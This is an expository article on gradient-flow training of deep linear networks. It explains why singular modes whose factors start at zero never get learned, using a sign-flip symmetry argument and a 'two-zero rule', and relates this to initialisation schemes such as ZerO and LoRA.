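# Zero initialisation in deep linear networks: why modes that start at zero stay there, and how the rest are learned

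## What are deep linear networks, singular modes and gradient flow?

A deep linear network is a neural network with the nonlinear parts taken out. An ordinary neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry. Without activation functions only the multiplications remain, and an input $x$ comes out as

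$$W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x,$$

where $L$, the depth, is the number of weight matrices. The product $W = W_L \cdots W_1$ is itself a single matrix, so depth adds nothing to what the network can compute. It does change how the network learns, because training adjusts the separate matrices and never touches the product directly.

Theorists use deep linear networks as a simplified model of how deep networks train. If the weights that carry some component of the target all start at exactly zero, training never changes them, and the network learns only the other components. If the weights start very small, the network tends to learn the components one after another, with long pauses between them. Stating these facts precisely takes some linear algebra and one differential equation.

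### The loss

Training starts from pairs of inputs $x_i$ and desired outputs $y_i$, and tries to shrink the squared error, half the sum of $\|y_i - W x_i\|^2$ over all pairs. A common simplification is to assume whitened inputs: inputs rescaled so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally strong, or in symbols $\sum_i x_i x_i^T = I$. Expanding the square then shows that the data enter only through one matrix, $M = \sum_i y_i x_i^T$. Up to a constant that no weight can change, the error equals

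$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| W_L \cdots W_1 - M \|_F^2 .$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The network is trained to make the product of its matrices equal to the target $M$.

The survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, derives the same formula without whitening by absorbing the inputs into the first weight matrix. This works for studying the shape of the loss but is less suitable for studying the path of training, because rescaling a weight also rescales how fast it moves. Whitened inputs avoid this problem.

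### Splitting the target into modes

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^T .$$

The $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the singular values $s_k$ are non-negative numbers, listed from largest to smallest. Each term of the sum is a singular mode. It multiplies the input's component along $v_k$ by $s_k$ and outputs the result along $u_k$.

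A mode can correspond to a meaningful distinction in the data. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a toy dataset with four items (canary, salmon, oak, rose) and properties such as "can move" and "has petals". One mode separates animals from plants. Its input vector is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for the oak and the rose, and its output vector is positive for moving and negative for having roots. Two other modes separate bird from fish and flower from tree.

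The running example from here on is a 3 by 3 target with singular values 3, 2 and 1:

$$M = 3\,u_1 v_1^T + 2\,u_2 v_2^T + 1\,u_3 v_3^T .$$

We can safely picture the $u_k$ and $v_k$ as the coordinate axes, which makes $M$ the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2, 1.

The mode amplitude $w_k = u_k^T W v_k$ measures how much of mode $k$ the network contains at a given moment. An untrained network with $W = 0$ has all three amplitudes at zero and a loss of $\tfrac12(9 + 4 + 1) = 7$. A fully trained one has amplitudes 3, 2 and 1 and a loss of zero. In between, the loss is half the sum of the squared gaps $(s_k - w_k)^2$, plus a penalty for any cross-talk, which is output along $u_j$ in response to input along $v_k$ when $j \neq k$.

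### Gradient flow

Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the sequence of updates becomes a differential equation. Theorists often prefer it because, as Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, point out, such equations may have solutions in closed form. For two layers and a unit learning rate it reads

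$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^T (M - W_2 W_1), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (M - W_2 W_1)\, W_1^T .$$

The term in brackets is the remaining error. Each layer's weights change in proportion to that error multiplied by the other layer's weights. The network's output is linear in its input, but its training is nonlinear because the right-hand sides contain products of up to three weights. With more layers, each matrix likewise changes in proportion to the error times all the other matrices.

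These equations couple every weight to every other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) decoupled them in two steps in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

The first step is a change of coordinates. Collect the $u_k$ as the columns of a matrix $U$, the $v_k$ as the columns of $V$, and the singular values on the diagonal of $S$, so that $M = U S V^T$. Now write $W_1 = \bar W_1 V^T$ and $W_2 = U \bar W_2$. Because $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect, they cancel out of the equations and leave

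$$\frac{d\bar W_1}{dt} = \bar W_2^T (S - \bar W_2 \bar W_1), \qquad \frac{d\bar W_2}{dt} = (S - \bar W_2 \bar W_1)\, \bar W_1^T .$$

The target is now diagonal, which is why picturing the running example as a diagonal matrix costs nothing. The modes still interact, though. Let the vector $a_k$ hold the weights that lead from input direction $v_k$ into the hidden layer, and $b_k$ the weights that lead from the hidden layer to output direction $u_k$. Then

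$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = (s_k - a_k \cdot b_k)\, b_k \;-\; \sum_{j \neq k} (a_k \cdot b_j)\, b_j ,$$

with a mirror-image equation for $b_k$. The first term makes the two halves of a mode strengthen each other until their product reaches $s_k$. The sum is a kind of competition: it pushes $a_k$ away from the output weights of every other mode until the modes no longer share directions in the hidden layer.

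The second step removes the competition by a choice of starting weights. Suppose $\bar W_1$ and $\bar W_2$ both start diagonal. Every matrix on the right-hand side is then diagonal too, so no off-diagonal entry ever has a reason to appear, and the two matrices stay diagonal for good. This is an aligned initialisation: the singular vectors of the starting weights match those of the target, and they match from one layer to the next. (The hidden layer may also carry an arbitrary rotation, as long as both matrices share it.) All that remains of mode $k$ is one number from each layer. Dropping the index, call them $a$ and $b$:

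$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

These two numbers are the factors of the mode, and its amplitude is their product, $w = ab$. In the running example, the 18 weights of a two-layer network reduce to three pairs that evolve independently, with $s = 3$, $s = 2$ and $s = 1$. At depth $L$ a mode has $L$ factors, and each changes at a rate equal to $(s - w)$ times the product of the other $L - 1$ factors. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer construction for gradient descent with finite steps, and aligned weights stay aligned there too.

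An aligned start is artificial, because constructing one normally requires the singular vectors of $M$, which are a good part of the answer that training is supposed to find. Saxe and colleagues used it to get equations they could solve, then checked by simulation that the solutions also fit small random starts reasonably well. The extent of that agreement is discussed in later sections. Wendin and Altafini call this start "decoupled" and use "aligned" for a weaker condition, in which the layers match each other but need not match the target. Training does not generally preserve this weaker condition.

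### What depth changes

With a single layer there is nothing to multiply. The gradient flow is $dW/dt = M - W$, and each mode obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s - w .$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the solution is $w = s(1 - e^{-t})$. At time 1 the three modes of the running example have reached about 1.90, 1.26 and 0.63, each about 63% of its final value. Stronger modes grow faster in absolute terms, but all modes reach the same fraction of their final values at any given time, and starting at exactly zero doesn't prevent any of them from being learned. Gidel and colleagues likewise contrast the one-layer model, which learns its components simultaneously, with the two-layer model, which learns them in sequence from a vanishingly small start.

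For two layers, the product rule applied to $w = ab$ gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - w).$$

The only difference from depth one is the multiplier $a^2 + b^2$, and nearly everything in the later sections follows from it or its counterpart for deeper networks. When both factors are 0.01, the multiplier is 0.0002, so the mode starts learning 5,000 times more slowly than in a one-layer network. As the factors grow, so does the multiplier, and learning speeds up.

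### Why study a network that can only be linear?

Researchers study deep linear networks to isolate the influence of depth in deep learning, although a single matrix would be the better choice for a practical task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes them as a tractable model of that influence, without the complications of activation functions.

Deep linear networks are worth studying for three reasons. First, their loss is non-convex. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points, and gradient descent has simple guarantees for convex functions. In the strongest mode of the running example, the factors $(\sqrt3, \sqrt3)$ and $(-\sqrt3, -\sqrt3)$ both give an amplitude of 3 and an error of zero, but halfway between them lies $(0, 0)$, where the error is 4.5. The loss is convex at depth one, so the non-convexity comes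 entirely from multiplying layers. Second, training shows the long plateaus and sudden drops in error that Saxe and colleagues were trying to explain in nonlinear networks. Third, the equations can be solved, at least from suitable starting points. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces the first exact solution to work by Fukumizu in 1998.

This combination makes the model something like a textbook problem in physics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list it among the field's solvable settings, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. *Position* (2025) goes further and calls on researchers to prioritise layered structure over activation functions until they have found the limits of layered structure. The lessons may not carry over to nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues found that a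 nonlinear network behaved much like their linear one on a particular task, but added that this probably depends on the task.

### Fixed points, saddles and balanced weights

The remaining terms describe where training can stop or slow down. Nearly all the examples use the two-factor system, whose loss is $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$.

A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient flow leaves the weights unchanged. For $s = 3$, the fixed points are $(0,0)$ and every pair with $ab = 3$, such as $(1, 3)$ or $(\sqrt3, \sqrt3)$.

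A minimum is a fixed point with no lower loss nearby, and it is global if no point anywhere has a lower loss. All the pairs with $ab = 3$ are global minima, and they form a continuous curve. Under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared loss is global. So if training stalls at a fixed point with a loss above the global minimum, that point must be a saddle.

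A saddle is a fixed point from which some direction leads downhill. The point $(0,0)$ is a saddle because increasing both factors together lowers the loss. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, distinguish strict from non-strict saddles. At a strict saddle, the second derivative of the loss is negative in some direction. Near $(0,0)$ the two-factor loss is roughly $\tfrac12 s^2 - s\,ab$, which becomes $\tfrac12 s^2 - s a^2$ along the diagonal $a = b$, so this saddle is strict. At a non-strict saddle, no second derivative is negative, and the loss decreases only through higher-order terms. With a third factor $c$, the loss near the origin is roughly $\tfrac12 s^2 - s\,abc$. All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the saddle is non-strict, and a step of size 0.01 in each factor lowers the loss by only about a millionth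 of $s$.

Every saddle is strict in a linear network with one hidden layer, but networks with two or more also have non-strict saddles, including the all-zero network. Achour and colleagues trained linear networks of depth five on random data with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, starting each run at a modest distance from a saddle. Runs that began near a strict saddle escaped quickly, but most of those near a non-strict one stayed on a plateau for so many passes through the data that an observer could think training had finished.

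The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, or the number of modes it contains. The target in the running example has rank 3. When a network has learned only the target's strongest mode, the product of its weight matrices has rank 1. A product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so a network with a hidden layer of two units can learn at most two modes.

Weights are balanced when neighbouring layers satisfy $W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^T$, which for a single mode means that all its factors have the same size. Gradient flow preserves the difference between the two sides. In the two-factor system, $a^2$ and $b^2$ both change at the rate $2ab(s - ab)$, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. This difference remains zero from a start at $(0.01, 0.01)$ and 0.0003 from a start at $(0.02, 0.01)$, which is negligible once the factors exceed 1. A small start is therefore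 nearly balanced, and by the end of training each of a mode's $L$ factors has a size close to $s^{1/L}$. Finite steps preserve the difference only approximately. Balance and alignment are separate conditions, but papers often assume both, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) does when analysing noisy training.

An invariant set is a set of weights that training never leaves once it is inside. Any fixed point is an invariant set by itself. Much larger examples include the aligned weights, the line $a = b$ in the two-factor system, and the weights for which both factors of a chosen mode are exactly zero.

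## Why does a mode that starts at zero stay at zero?

In the running example with two layers and an aligned start, suppose the weakest mode starts with factors $a = b = 0$. Gradient flow then learns the modes of strength 3 and 2 but leaves the weakest at zero forever, even though learning it would remove the last $\tfrac12$ of the loss. This follows in a few lines from the differential equations. It can also be proved using only a symmetry of the loss, and that proof is more useful for networks whose equations are too complicated to analyse directly.

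### The direct proof

In the two-factor equations, each factor changes at a rate equal to the error $s - ab$ times the other factor. At $a = b = 0$, the error is $s$, but each rate is $s$ times zero, so both factors stay at zero.

Staying at zero is the only solution for a mode that starts there. By a standard theorem, a differential equation with a smooth right-hand side has exactly one solution through each point, and the right-hand sides here are polynomials, which are smooth. Without smoothness, a solution that starts at zero can leave it. For example, $dw/dt = \sqrt{w}$ with $w(0) = 0$ has both $w = 0$ and $w = t^2/4$ as solutions.

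Uniqueness keeps an inactive mode inactive under gradient flow, and it also prevents an active mode from becoming inactive. If a path from elsewhere reached $(0,0)$ at some finite time, it would share that point with the solution that stays there, and two different solutions can't share a point. A path can still get ever closer to zero without reaching it. From $(1, -1)$ with $s = 3$, for example, the factors keep opposite signs and equal magnitudes, which shrink to about 0.043 at time 1 and 0.002 at time 2.

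A mode that starts at zero stays there even without an aligned start. In the general two-layer equations for the weight vectors $a_k$ and $b_k$ of mode $k$, every term contains at least one of these two vectors as a factor, including the terms for competition with other modes. If both vectors are zero, all the terms vanish, even while the other modes are still competing for directions in the hidden layer. The argument relies on whitened inputs, since correlations between inputs can couple one mode to another.

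Saxe and colleagues already used such zeros in 2013. They picked a set of perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, assigned one mode to each, and set the weights of all the remaining modes to zero. Training preserves this arrangement, so they called it an invariant manifold (a smooth invariant set) "where the modes evolve independently of each other". The zeros were mostly a practical necessity, because a hidden layer with two units has only two perpendicular directions, which leaves none for the third mode of the running example.

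### The proof by symmetry

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, and let $R$ be the operation that reverses the signs of $a$ and $b$ and leaves the other weights unchanged. The proof has three premises.

1. The flip leaves the loss unchanged: $\mathcal{L}(R\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The loss depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their product, and $(-a)(-b) = ab$.
2. The flip is orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles. Differentiating both sides of the first premise gives $R^T \nabla\mathcal{L}(R\theta) = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. For an orthogonal $R$ the transpose is the inverse, so $\nabla\mathcal{L}(R\theta) = R\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. In words, the gradient at the flipped point is the flipped gradient.
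3. The starting point is one that the flip leaves in place, so $R\theta = \theta$. These are the points with $a = b = 0$ and any values at all for the other weights.

Substituting the third premise into the second gives $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = R\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The gradient equals its own flip, so its $a$ and $b$ components must be zero. The gradient therefore never moves the weights out of the set $a = b = 0$, although the other weights can still change.

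We still need to show that if the velocity points along a set at every point of the set, a path that starts in the set stays there. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, do this by first solving the differential equation restricted to the set. Because the velocity never points out of the set, this solution also solves the full equation, and by uniqueness it is the only one.

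Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proved a general version for any twice-differentiable loss with a mirror symmetry, meaning that reflecting the weights in some plane or lower-dimensional subspace leaves the loss unchanged. If the weights lie in that subspace, so does the gradient. One corollary covers any loss that stays the same when one group of weights is multiplied by a number $\rho$ and another is divided by it. If both groups are zero, so are their gradients. Ziyin notes in a footnote that the result depends only on the reflection, which here is the case $\rho = -1$, and not on the whole continuous family of rescalings.

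The proof needs all three premises, and small changes to the two-factor system are enough to break it.

The flip changes the loss if we add a skip connection to each layer, a path that carries the input past the weight unchanged. The amplitude becomes $(1 + a)(1 + b)$, which is 1 at $a = b = 0$. There, $a$ changes at the rate $s - 1$, which is 2 for the strongest mode of the running example, so the weights move away from zero. Ziyin saw the same effect when training a product of two matrices with noisy gradients. Strong noise drove the product towards low rank, but the product always kept full rank after skip connections removed the symmetry.

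The orthogonality condition is easier to overlook. The map $(a, b) \to (2b, a/2)$ preserves the product $ab$, and hence the loss, and fixes every point on the line $a = 2b$, but gradient flow doesn't stay on that line. At $(0.02, 0.01)$ with $s = 3$, $a$ grows at about 0.03 and $b$ at about 0.06, whereas staying on the line would require $a$ to grow twice as fast as $b$. The swap $(a, b) \to (b, a)$ is orthogonal, and the line it fixes, $a = b$, is invariant. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that a map can preserve a model's output everywhere without its fixed points forming an invariant set.

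If training starts at a point that the flip moves, such as $(0.01, 0)$, the first two premises relate the gradient there to the gradient at $(-0.01, 0)$ but don't restrict the value of either. With $s = 3$, the factor that starts at zero initially grows at a rate of 0.03.

### More than two layers: the two-zero rule

At depth $L$ an aligned mode has factors $a_1, \dots, a_L$ with product $w$, and

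$$\frac{da_l}{dt} = (s - w) \prod_{m \neq l} a_m .$$

If at least two factors are zero, the product on the right contains a zero for every $l$, so none of the $L$ factors changes, including the non-zero ones. If exactly one factor is zero, its rate of change is $s$ times the product of the others. When the target contains the mode ($s > 0$), this rate isn't zero, so the factor moves. Such a mode is therefore stuck at zero exactly when at least two of its factors are zero.

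For a mode of strength 2 in a three-layer network, factors that start at $(0, 0, 0.5)$ never change. If they start at $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ instead, the first factor starts growing at a rate of $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, and the network learns the mode.

The symmetry proof extends to products of any length because flipping the signs of two factors leaves the product unchanged. It shows that two factors that start at zero stay at zero, but only the direct calculation shows that the remaining factors also stop changing. Flipping a single factor changes the loss from $\tfrac12(s - w)^2$ to $\tfrac12(s + w)^2$, so a single zero factor is not held at zero unless $s = 0$. In that case the target contains none of the mode, and an amplitude of zero is already correct.

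A version of the rule holds at any depth without alignment. Suppose that the first layer does not respond to the input direction $v_k$, so $W_1 v_k = 0$, and that the last layer has no output along $u_k$, so $u_k^T W_L = 0$. Reversing the sign of both the first layer's response to $v_k$ and the last layer's output along $u_k$ leaves the amplitude of mode $k$ unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. It changes the sign of the mode's cross-talk with other modes, but the loss contains only the square of the cross-talk, so the loss is unchanged too. Since this flip is orthogonal and does not change the starting point, training keeps $W_1 v_k$ and $u_k^T W_L$ at zero, and the network never learns mode $k$, whatever the weights of the layers in between.

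### The balanced equation and the one-layer exception

When all $L$ factors of a mode have the same size, each is $w^{1/L}$, and the product rule gives a single equation for the amplitude:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = L\, w^{\,2 - 2/L}\,(s - w).$$

Saxe and colleagues derived this equation for deep linear networks. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found the same exponent in a simpler model, which raises each of its weights to the power $L$. For two or more layers the right-hand side is zero at $w = 0$, as the two-zero rule requires. For two layers the solution is also short enough to check directly:

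$$w(t) = \frac{s\, w_0\, e^{2st}}{s + w_0\,(e^{2st} - 1)} .$$

A starting amplitude $w_0 = 0$ makes it zero at all times.

With one layer the exponent is $2 - 2 = 0$, so the factor that vanishes at $w = 0$ disappears and the mode leaves zero at speed $s$. Zhao and colleagues prove a much broader result for models whose output is linear in their weights, where each weight multiplies a function of the input that no combination of the other functions can reproduce. In these models, the only smooth set of weights that is invariant for every dataset and every loss is the space of all weights, so permanent zeros of this sort require weights that multiply each other.

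Two layers are just enough to keep a mode at zero, because the exponent is 1 at $L = 2$ and rises towards 2 as the depth grows. If the exponent were below 1, as in $dw/dt = \sqrt{w}$, a mode could leave zero spontaneously. At 1 or above, the time a mode needs to reach any given size grows without limit as its starting amplitude shrinks to zero.

A mode can have zero amplitude and still grow. For example, the factors $(1, 0)$ have amplitude zero, but the amplitude starts growing at speed $s$, as it would in a one-layer network. The balanced equation excludes this case because it assumes factors of equal size, so in it $w = 0$ means that every factor is zero.

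### How unequal factors keep a mode away from zero

The conserved difference $c = a^2 - b^2$ keeps small starting weights nearly balanced, and it also prevents a mode with $c \neq 0$ from reaching the stuck point, where $c$ would have to be zero. Because $a^2 + b^2$ is never smaller than $|c|$, the path stays at least $\sqrt{|c|}$ from the origin.

The same inequality gives a guaranteed learning speed. The gap $s - w$ shrinks at the rate $a^2 + b^2$ relative to its size, so

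$$|s - w(t)| \le |s - w(0)|\, e^{-|c|\,t} .$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$, the constant is 1, so the gap closes at least as fast as it would with a single layer. Starting from $(0.02, 0.01)$, the guaranteed rate is only 0.0003. The actual rate soon becomes far higher because the factors grow, but even the guaranteed rate is enough to prevent the mode from stalling permanently.

The remaining starting points have $c = 0$ and form two lines, $a = b$ and $a = -b$. On $a = b$, the factors grow together until the network has learned the mode, unless they start at exactly zero. On $a = -b$, the amplitude is negative and the factors shrink towards zero, as in the earlier example from $(1, -1)$. The network therefore fails to learn a mode with $s > 0$ only when it starts on the line $a = -b$, which includes the origin.

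Very close to the origin, $a + b$ grows like $e^{st}$ and $a - b$ decays like $e^{-st}$, so a mode at exactly zero stays there, but almost any small displacement makes it grow. Ziyin finds the same two directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, at the origin of a two-layer network with the activation function tanh, which is nearly linear for small inputs.

The constant and the stuck point come from different members of one family of symmetries, the rescalings $a \to \lambda a$, $b \to b/\lambda$. Saxe and colleagues trace the constant to the continuous rescalings through Noether's theorem, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities. The stuck point follows from the sign flip $\lambda = -1$ alone.

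At depth $L$, the difference $a_i^2 - a_j^2$ stays constant during training for every pair of factors, so a path can approach a point with two zeros only if its two smallest factors start with the same size. If their squares differ by $\delta$, every factor except the smallest has a square of at least $\delta$ throughout training. The gap $s - w$ then shrinks at a relative rate of at least $\delta^{L-1}$. This lower bound can be very small when $\delta$ is small and there are many layers.

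### All-zero networks and identical hidden units

A network of two or more layers whose weights are all zero is the extreme case of the two-zero rule. Every mode is inactive and every gradient is zero, so the loss in the running example stays at 7. Two zero matrices are enough to cause this, even if the other layers are random, because each layer's gradient contains every other layer as a factor.

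A network can also be trapped when none of its weights are zero. Suppose two hidden units have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. Swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, and a swap is orthogonal, so the proof by symmetry applies and the units stay identical. Ziyin proves this for any two groups of weights that can be swapped without changing the loss. The gradient needn't be zero, so the two units' weights can change, but they always change by the same amount.

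If all three hidden units in the running example start out identical, the product $W_2 W_1$ has rank 1 throughout training. At best, the network learns the strongest mode, so its loss never falls below $\tfrac12(4 + 1) = 2.5$. This can happen even if all three mode amplitudes are non-zero at the start, so checking the amplitudes alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

In a linear network, we can replace two hidden units with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. This rotates the hidden layer without changing the output or the course of training. If the original units are identical, the incoming and outgoing weights of the difference are all zero, so identical units are a case of zero initialisation.

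The trap also appears in practical networks. *ZerO Initialization* (Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2021) tested a scheme called ConstNet, which makes the features within each layer identical at the start. An 18-layer image classifier initialised with ConstNet misclassified 72.39% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. With GPU operations whose results vary slightly from run to run, the error fell to 5.41%, because these tiny differences were enough to make the units distinct. Such differences are less able to disturb weights that are individually zero, since a computer's product of zero and any finite number is exactly zero.

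### Initialisation schemes that zero one factor

Starting a network with an output of zero can be useful. Under the two-zero rule, this is safe if exactly one factor in each product is zero.

*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (Wu, Wang and Ma, 2019) proposes zero-asymmetric initialisation, which sets the last layer to zero and every other layer to the identity matrix. For a square target, each mode then has the factors $(1, \dots, 1, 0)$. The identity and zero matrices are the same in any set of perpendicular axes, so this initialisation is aligned with every target and can be used without knowing the singular vectors in advance.

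The smallest factor of each mode is 0 and the next is 1, so $\delta = 1$ and every gap closes at a relative rate of at least 1. Wu and colleagues reach the same bound with matrices. The conserved difference between the last two layers implies that

$$W_{L-1} W_{L-1}^T = I + W_L^T W_L$$

throughout training, so the singular values of the second-to-last layer never drop below 1. The layers below it are balanced against it, and none of them can shrink the signal either. The squared size of the last layer's gradient is therefore always at least twice the loss, which gives

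$$\mathcal{L}(t) \le e^{-2t}\,\mathcal{L}(0)$$

for every target and every depth. In the running example the loss falls from 7 to at most 0.95 by time 1. A one-layer network starting from zero would follow this bound exactly, so in continuous time the deep network is never slower.

Finite steps weaken the guarantee because the learning rate has to shrink as the network's depth $L$ grows. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows at most like $L^3$. In their experiments, it grew roughly like $L$ for random targets and like $\sqrt L$ when the target was minus the identity.

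That last target also shows how a zero in the initialisation helps gradient descent avoid the saddle. In the simplest case, two factors must reach a product of $-1$. With a negative target, the two lines switch roles, and $a = b$ now leads into the saddle. Starting every layer near the identity puts the factors almost on this line. From $(0.999, 1.001)$, gradient descent stayed near the origin for a long time, while from $(1, 0)$ it went directly to a solution. Wu and colleagues then trained six-layer linear networks on the matrix version of the task. Only two of the five runs that began near the identity escaped the saddle within the allotted steps, while the zero-asymmetric run never slowed down.

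Residual networks, which have a skip connection around each block of layers, can start with many more zero weights. Zou, Long and Gu (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* that deep linear residual networks can reach the global minimum with every hidden weight starting at zero, if the fixed input and output transformations are suitable. This is consistent with the two-zero rule, which applies to factors. A layer with a skip connection multiplies its input by $I + W$, so a zero weight matrix gives a factor of one rather than zero.

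The ZerO scheme applies this idea to practical networks. It sets the last convolution in each residual block to zero and builds the other layers from identity matrices and Hadamard matrices, which are fixed patterns of $+1$ and $-1$. Each block contains only one zero layer, and the skip connections keep the zero layers of different blocks from multiplying each other. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the same 18-layer classifier averaged 5.13% test error with ZerO and 5.15% with a standard random initialisation.

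In Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, each attention layer compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each value receives. Zhao and colleagues' initialisation, ZerO, sets both the key matrix and the value matrix to zero. In a linear network, two zero matrices in one product would stop all learning. An attention layer can still learn because it passes the query-key scores through the softmax function, which turns equal scores into equal, non-zero weights. The value matrix can therefore start learning at once, and the key matrix can follow as soon as the values differ. On a small language-modelling task, networks of 10 and 20 layers trained successfully with ZerO, while those with the standard initialisation diverged at both depths.

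Setting only one factor to zero is probably most widely used in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for fine-tuning large models with few trainable parameters. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The correction should start at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) note in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that setting both matrices to zero would start training at a saddle point, where no learning occurs. By default, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. The gradient of $A$ has $B$ as a factor, so only $B$ changes in the first step, and both can change afterwards.

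In the two-factor system, it doesn't matter which factor starts at zero, because $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ produce the same amplitude at all times. In LoRA, however, Hayou and colleagues found that zeroing $B$ works better on average than zeroing $A$. They explain this with an analysis of very wide networks, where starting with $B = 0$ allows larger learning rates, while starting with $A = 0$ leaves $B$ undertrained. The two-factor system has no width, so this difference can't arise there.

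*Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) recommends starting both LoRA matrices at non-zero values, which made training more robust to badly chosen learning rates, especially ones that were too small. This randomly disturbs the pretrained weights at the start, but in the experiments fine-tuning corrected the disturbance without any loss of performance, as long as the starting values were of a suitable size.

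## Which zeros persist on any data, and which depend on the data?

In the running example with two layers and an aligned start, each hidden unit can carry exactly one mode. Setting both factors of the weakest mode to zero gives that mode zero amplitude and leaves a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Those weights stay at zero on any data. The mode's amplitude also stays at zero if the inputs are whitened, but generally not otherwise.

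To separate the two, we have to drop the whitening assumption. The inputs then affect training through a second matrix, the input covariance $\Sigma = \sum_i x_i x_i^T$, alongside the input-output correlation $M$. Let $p_i$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$ and $q_i$ its outgoing weights, so that $W = \sum_i q_i p_i^T$. Gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} = (M - W\Sigma)\,p_i, \qquad \frac{dp_i}{dt} = (M - W\Sigma)^T q_i .$$

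If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are both zero, both rates are zero for every $M$ and every $\Sigma$.

For a unit that starts at zero, the sign-flip proof holds on any data, but for a mode it holds on whitened inputs and fails on correlated ones. Reversing the signs of the unit's weights $p_i$ and $q_i$ doesn't change the network's output for any input, so it doesn't change any loss on any dataset. Reversing a mode's weights doesn't change the loss on whitened inputs, but on correlated inputs the loss contains products of cross-talk and amplitudes, which change sign.

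### A zero mode that starts to grow

Keep only the two strongest modes of the running example, and let the two inputs have correlation $c$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network has two hidden units. One is aligned with mode 1, with incoming weights $p = (a, 0)$ and outgoing weights $q = (b, 0)$. All the weights of the other are zero. The error matrix and the rates of change are

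$$M - W\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 - ab & -c\,ab \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = a\begin{pmatrix} 3 - ab \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = b\begin{pmatrix} 3 - ab \\ -c\,ab \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only new entry is $-c\,ab$. With $a = b = \sqrt3$ and whitened inputs ($c = 0$), no weights change, because mode 1 is fully learned and mode 2 is inactive. With $c = 0.5$, the weight from input 2 immediately starts to change at a rate of about $-2.6$.

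This happens because output 1 is uncorrelated with input 2 in the data, but the network's prediction of output 1 is correlated with input 2, since it depends on input 1, which is correlated with input 2. Training removes this correlation by subtracting some of input 2, which gives the unit a negative incoming weight from input 2. The unit now helps to predict output 2, so its outgoing weight to output 2 starts changing at a rate of twice the new incoming weight and also becomes negative. The product of these two weights, which is the amplitude of mode 2, is therefore positive and grows.

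The unit that started at zero never helps, so $W$ has rank 1 throughout. Training ends at the best fit of rank 1, because the start already has a lower loss than any other point where a one-unit network could stall. For $c = 0.5$ that fit is

$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 3.79 & -2.66 \\ -1.78 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mode 2's amplitude has grown from zero to 1.25 without any increase in rank. The best linear fit of any rank is $M\Sigma^{-1}$, which has amplitudes of 4 and about 2.67 and needs both hidden units. The loss starts 4.17 above this fit's loss and ends 1.73 above it.

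A zero mode needn't limit the rank. Suppose instead that both units are non-zero but contribute only to mode 1, one with $(a, b) = (1, 2)$ and the other with $(1, 1)$. Their contributions add up to 3, and mode 2 also stays at zero on whitened inputs. Any non-zero correlation between the inputs, however, raises the rank of $W$ to 2 as soon as training begins. The network had enough units for a second mode from the start, and only the whitening kept mode 2 at zero.

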